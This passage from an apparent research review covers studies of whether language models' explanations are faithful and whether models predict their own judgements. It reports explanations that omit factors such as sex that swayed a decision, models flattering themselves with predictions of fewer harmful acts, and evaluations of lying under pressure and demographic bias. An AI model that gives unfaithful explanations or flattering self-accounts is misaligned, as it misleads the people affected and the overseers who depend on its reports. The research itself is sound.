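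The effects on hiring were of similar size, with several models favouring women or applicants with Black-sounding names by about 3 to 5 points. These are small average shifts, and the models' explanations often included the fact that influenced the decision, in which case the method doesn't count it as hidden. But a rejected applicant who read the explanation could not tell whether it left out something that had influenced the decision.

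Explanations can be incomplete and still useful. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how much they help an observer predict a model's answer to a similar case. Many of the questions were about people, such as whether an employee would soon leave. Five other models made the predictions, with and without the explanation, and the score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

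gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the share of errors removed, so a rise in accuracy from 80% to 86% is a gain of 30%. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also raised accuracy more than explanations other models wrote for the same answer, so they seem to contain some information that the other models' explanations lack.

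However, between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue and kill four men, when swerving would have killed four women. Its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the sexes, so that continuing would kill the women, it swerved and killed the men. Omitting the influence of sex in this way wasn't typical, though. In the task about predicting incomes, explanations were no more likely to mislead when the two people differed in sex or race, but were more likely to mislead when they differed in education or occupation.

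### Asking the model what it will do

The closest evidence on whether a model can predict its own judgements of people comes from research on refusals. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) asked four models whether they would refuse each of 300 requests, in three wordings, then made the same requests in fresh conversations. The last two columns cover requests that a model refused in some wordings but not others.

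| Model | All requests | Usually answered | Usually refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 77.8% | 78.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 66.0% | 69.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 55.6% | 66.7% |

The first column is less impressive than it looks, because most of the requests were easy to classify. Gondil sorted them into five levels of harm. Models almost never refused requests at the middle level and refused 57% of those at the level above. If they also answered everything in the two safest levels and refused everything in the most harmful one, a rule that predicts refusal for the two most harmful levels would be right about 93% of the time, without using any information about the particular model.

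The mixed cases are more informative. Someone who knew only that a model refuses one wording in three could be right 67% of the time by always predicting an answer. The Claude models were more accurate than that, so they could partly predict which wording would change the decision. GPT-5.2 was about as accurate as the rule, and Llama was no more accurate than it. GPT-5.2 also gave 80% of its wrong predictions with the highest confidence. Sonnet 4.5's confidence was a better guide to its accuracy, since its most confident predictions covered 85% of cases and were right 98.3% of the time.

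To separate self-knowledge from general knowledge, researchers have to compare a model's predictions about itself with an outsider's. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, made this comparison for nine evaluations of behaviour such as lying under pressure and giving up a correct answer when a user objects. They asked models how often they would behave in these ways in different situations. From a description alone, the models' predictions correlated at 0.04 with what they did. When the models saw the exact test questions, the correlation rose to 0.24, but it was 0.28 when they answered the same question about AI agents in general. The average measured behaviour of *other* models was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.53.

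Most of those evaluations aren't about judging people. The closest one measures whether decisions about a person change with the person's demographic group. On that evaluation, models' predictions from a description correlated with their actual behaviour at −0.11, while other models' behaviour correlated with it at 0.31. The models' answers about themselves were also flattering, in that they predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

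Training can make models a little better at predicting their own judgements. In an experiment described in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models to give random weights to the features of a choice. The weights the models reported correlated at about 0.5 with the real ones, though the models may have learned facts about their preferences without observing how they decide. Ambiguous cases look harder. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when two rules fitted a situation equally well, earlier models predicted which one they would follow only slightly better than chance.

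### What a forecast could look like

Outsiders can still predict the direction of some errors. All five models that Wu and Dreher tested attributed less malice than people did to a doctor who reported fraud to a newspaper, and so did the model whose activations Wu and Shi examined. Another model would probably make the same error, though nobody could say how large it would be.

Models also agree with each other fairly often. In the disputes that van Nuenen and Sachdeva studied, pairs of models gave the same verdict 71% of the time on average. Always guessing the most common verdict, that the other party was at fault, would have been right 56% of the time. Asking a second model is therefore an easy way to predict the first model's verdict, and clearly more accurate than always guessing the most common one.

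Running a model several times on the same dispute helps to identify verdicts that are more likely to change when the dispute is rewritten. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran a model 15 times on the same dispute, the more its verdicts varied, the more often rewriting the dispute changed them. The correlation ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek. Repetition misses some cases, because GPT-4.1 almost always gave the same verdict when rerun but still changed 17% of its verdicts when the perspective changed.

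A useful forecast would therefore give probabilities for the possible verdicts, and would state the model version, the prompt and the range of wordings it covers. Suppose the forecast is about Dana's missed deadline, and that across many fair descriptions of it a model answers "careless" 70% of the time, "circumstances" 20% and "can't tell" 10%. The Brier score, a standard measure for forecasts, compares the forecast probability q of each verdict with the outcome o, which is 1 for the verdict the model gives and 0 for the others:

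score = Σ (q − o)²

Lower is better. Averaged over all the descriptions, three forecasts would score as follows:

| Forecast | Average score |
|---|---|
| 70% careless, 20% circumstances, 10% can't tell | 0.46 |
| Certainly careless | 0.60 |
| One third each | 0.67 |

Even a perfect forecast scores 0.46, because the model's own judgements vary. A score of 0.48 is therefore almost as good as possible, although it looks poor compared with zero. Blandfort and Pawar make a similar allowance by estimating the highest correlation possible given the noise in each model's behaviour. The forecaster should also beat the easier alternative of asking another model about Dana, and do so on cases and wordings that nobody used to build the forecast.
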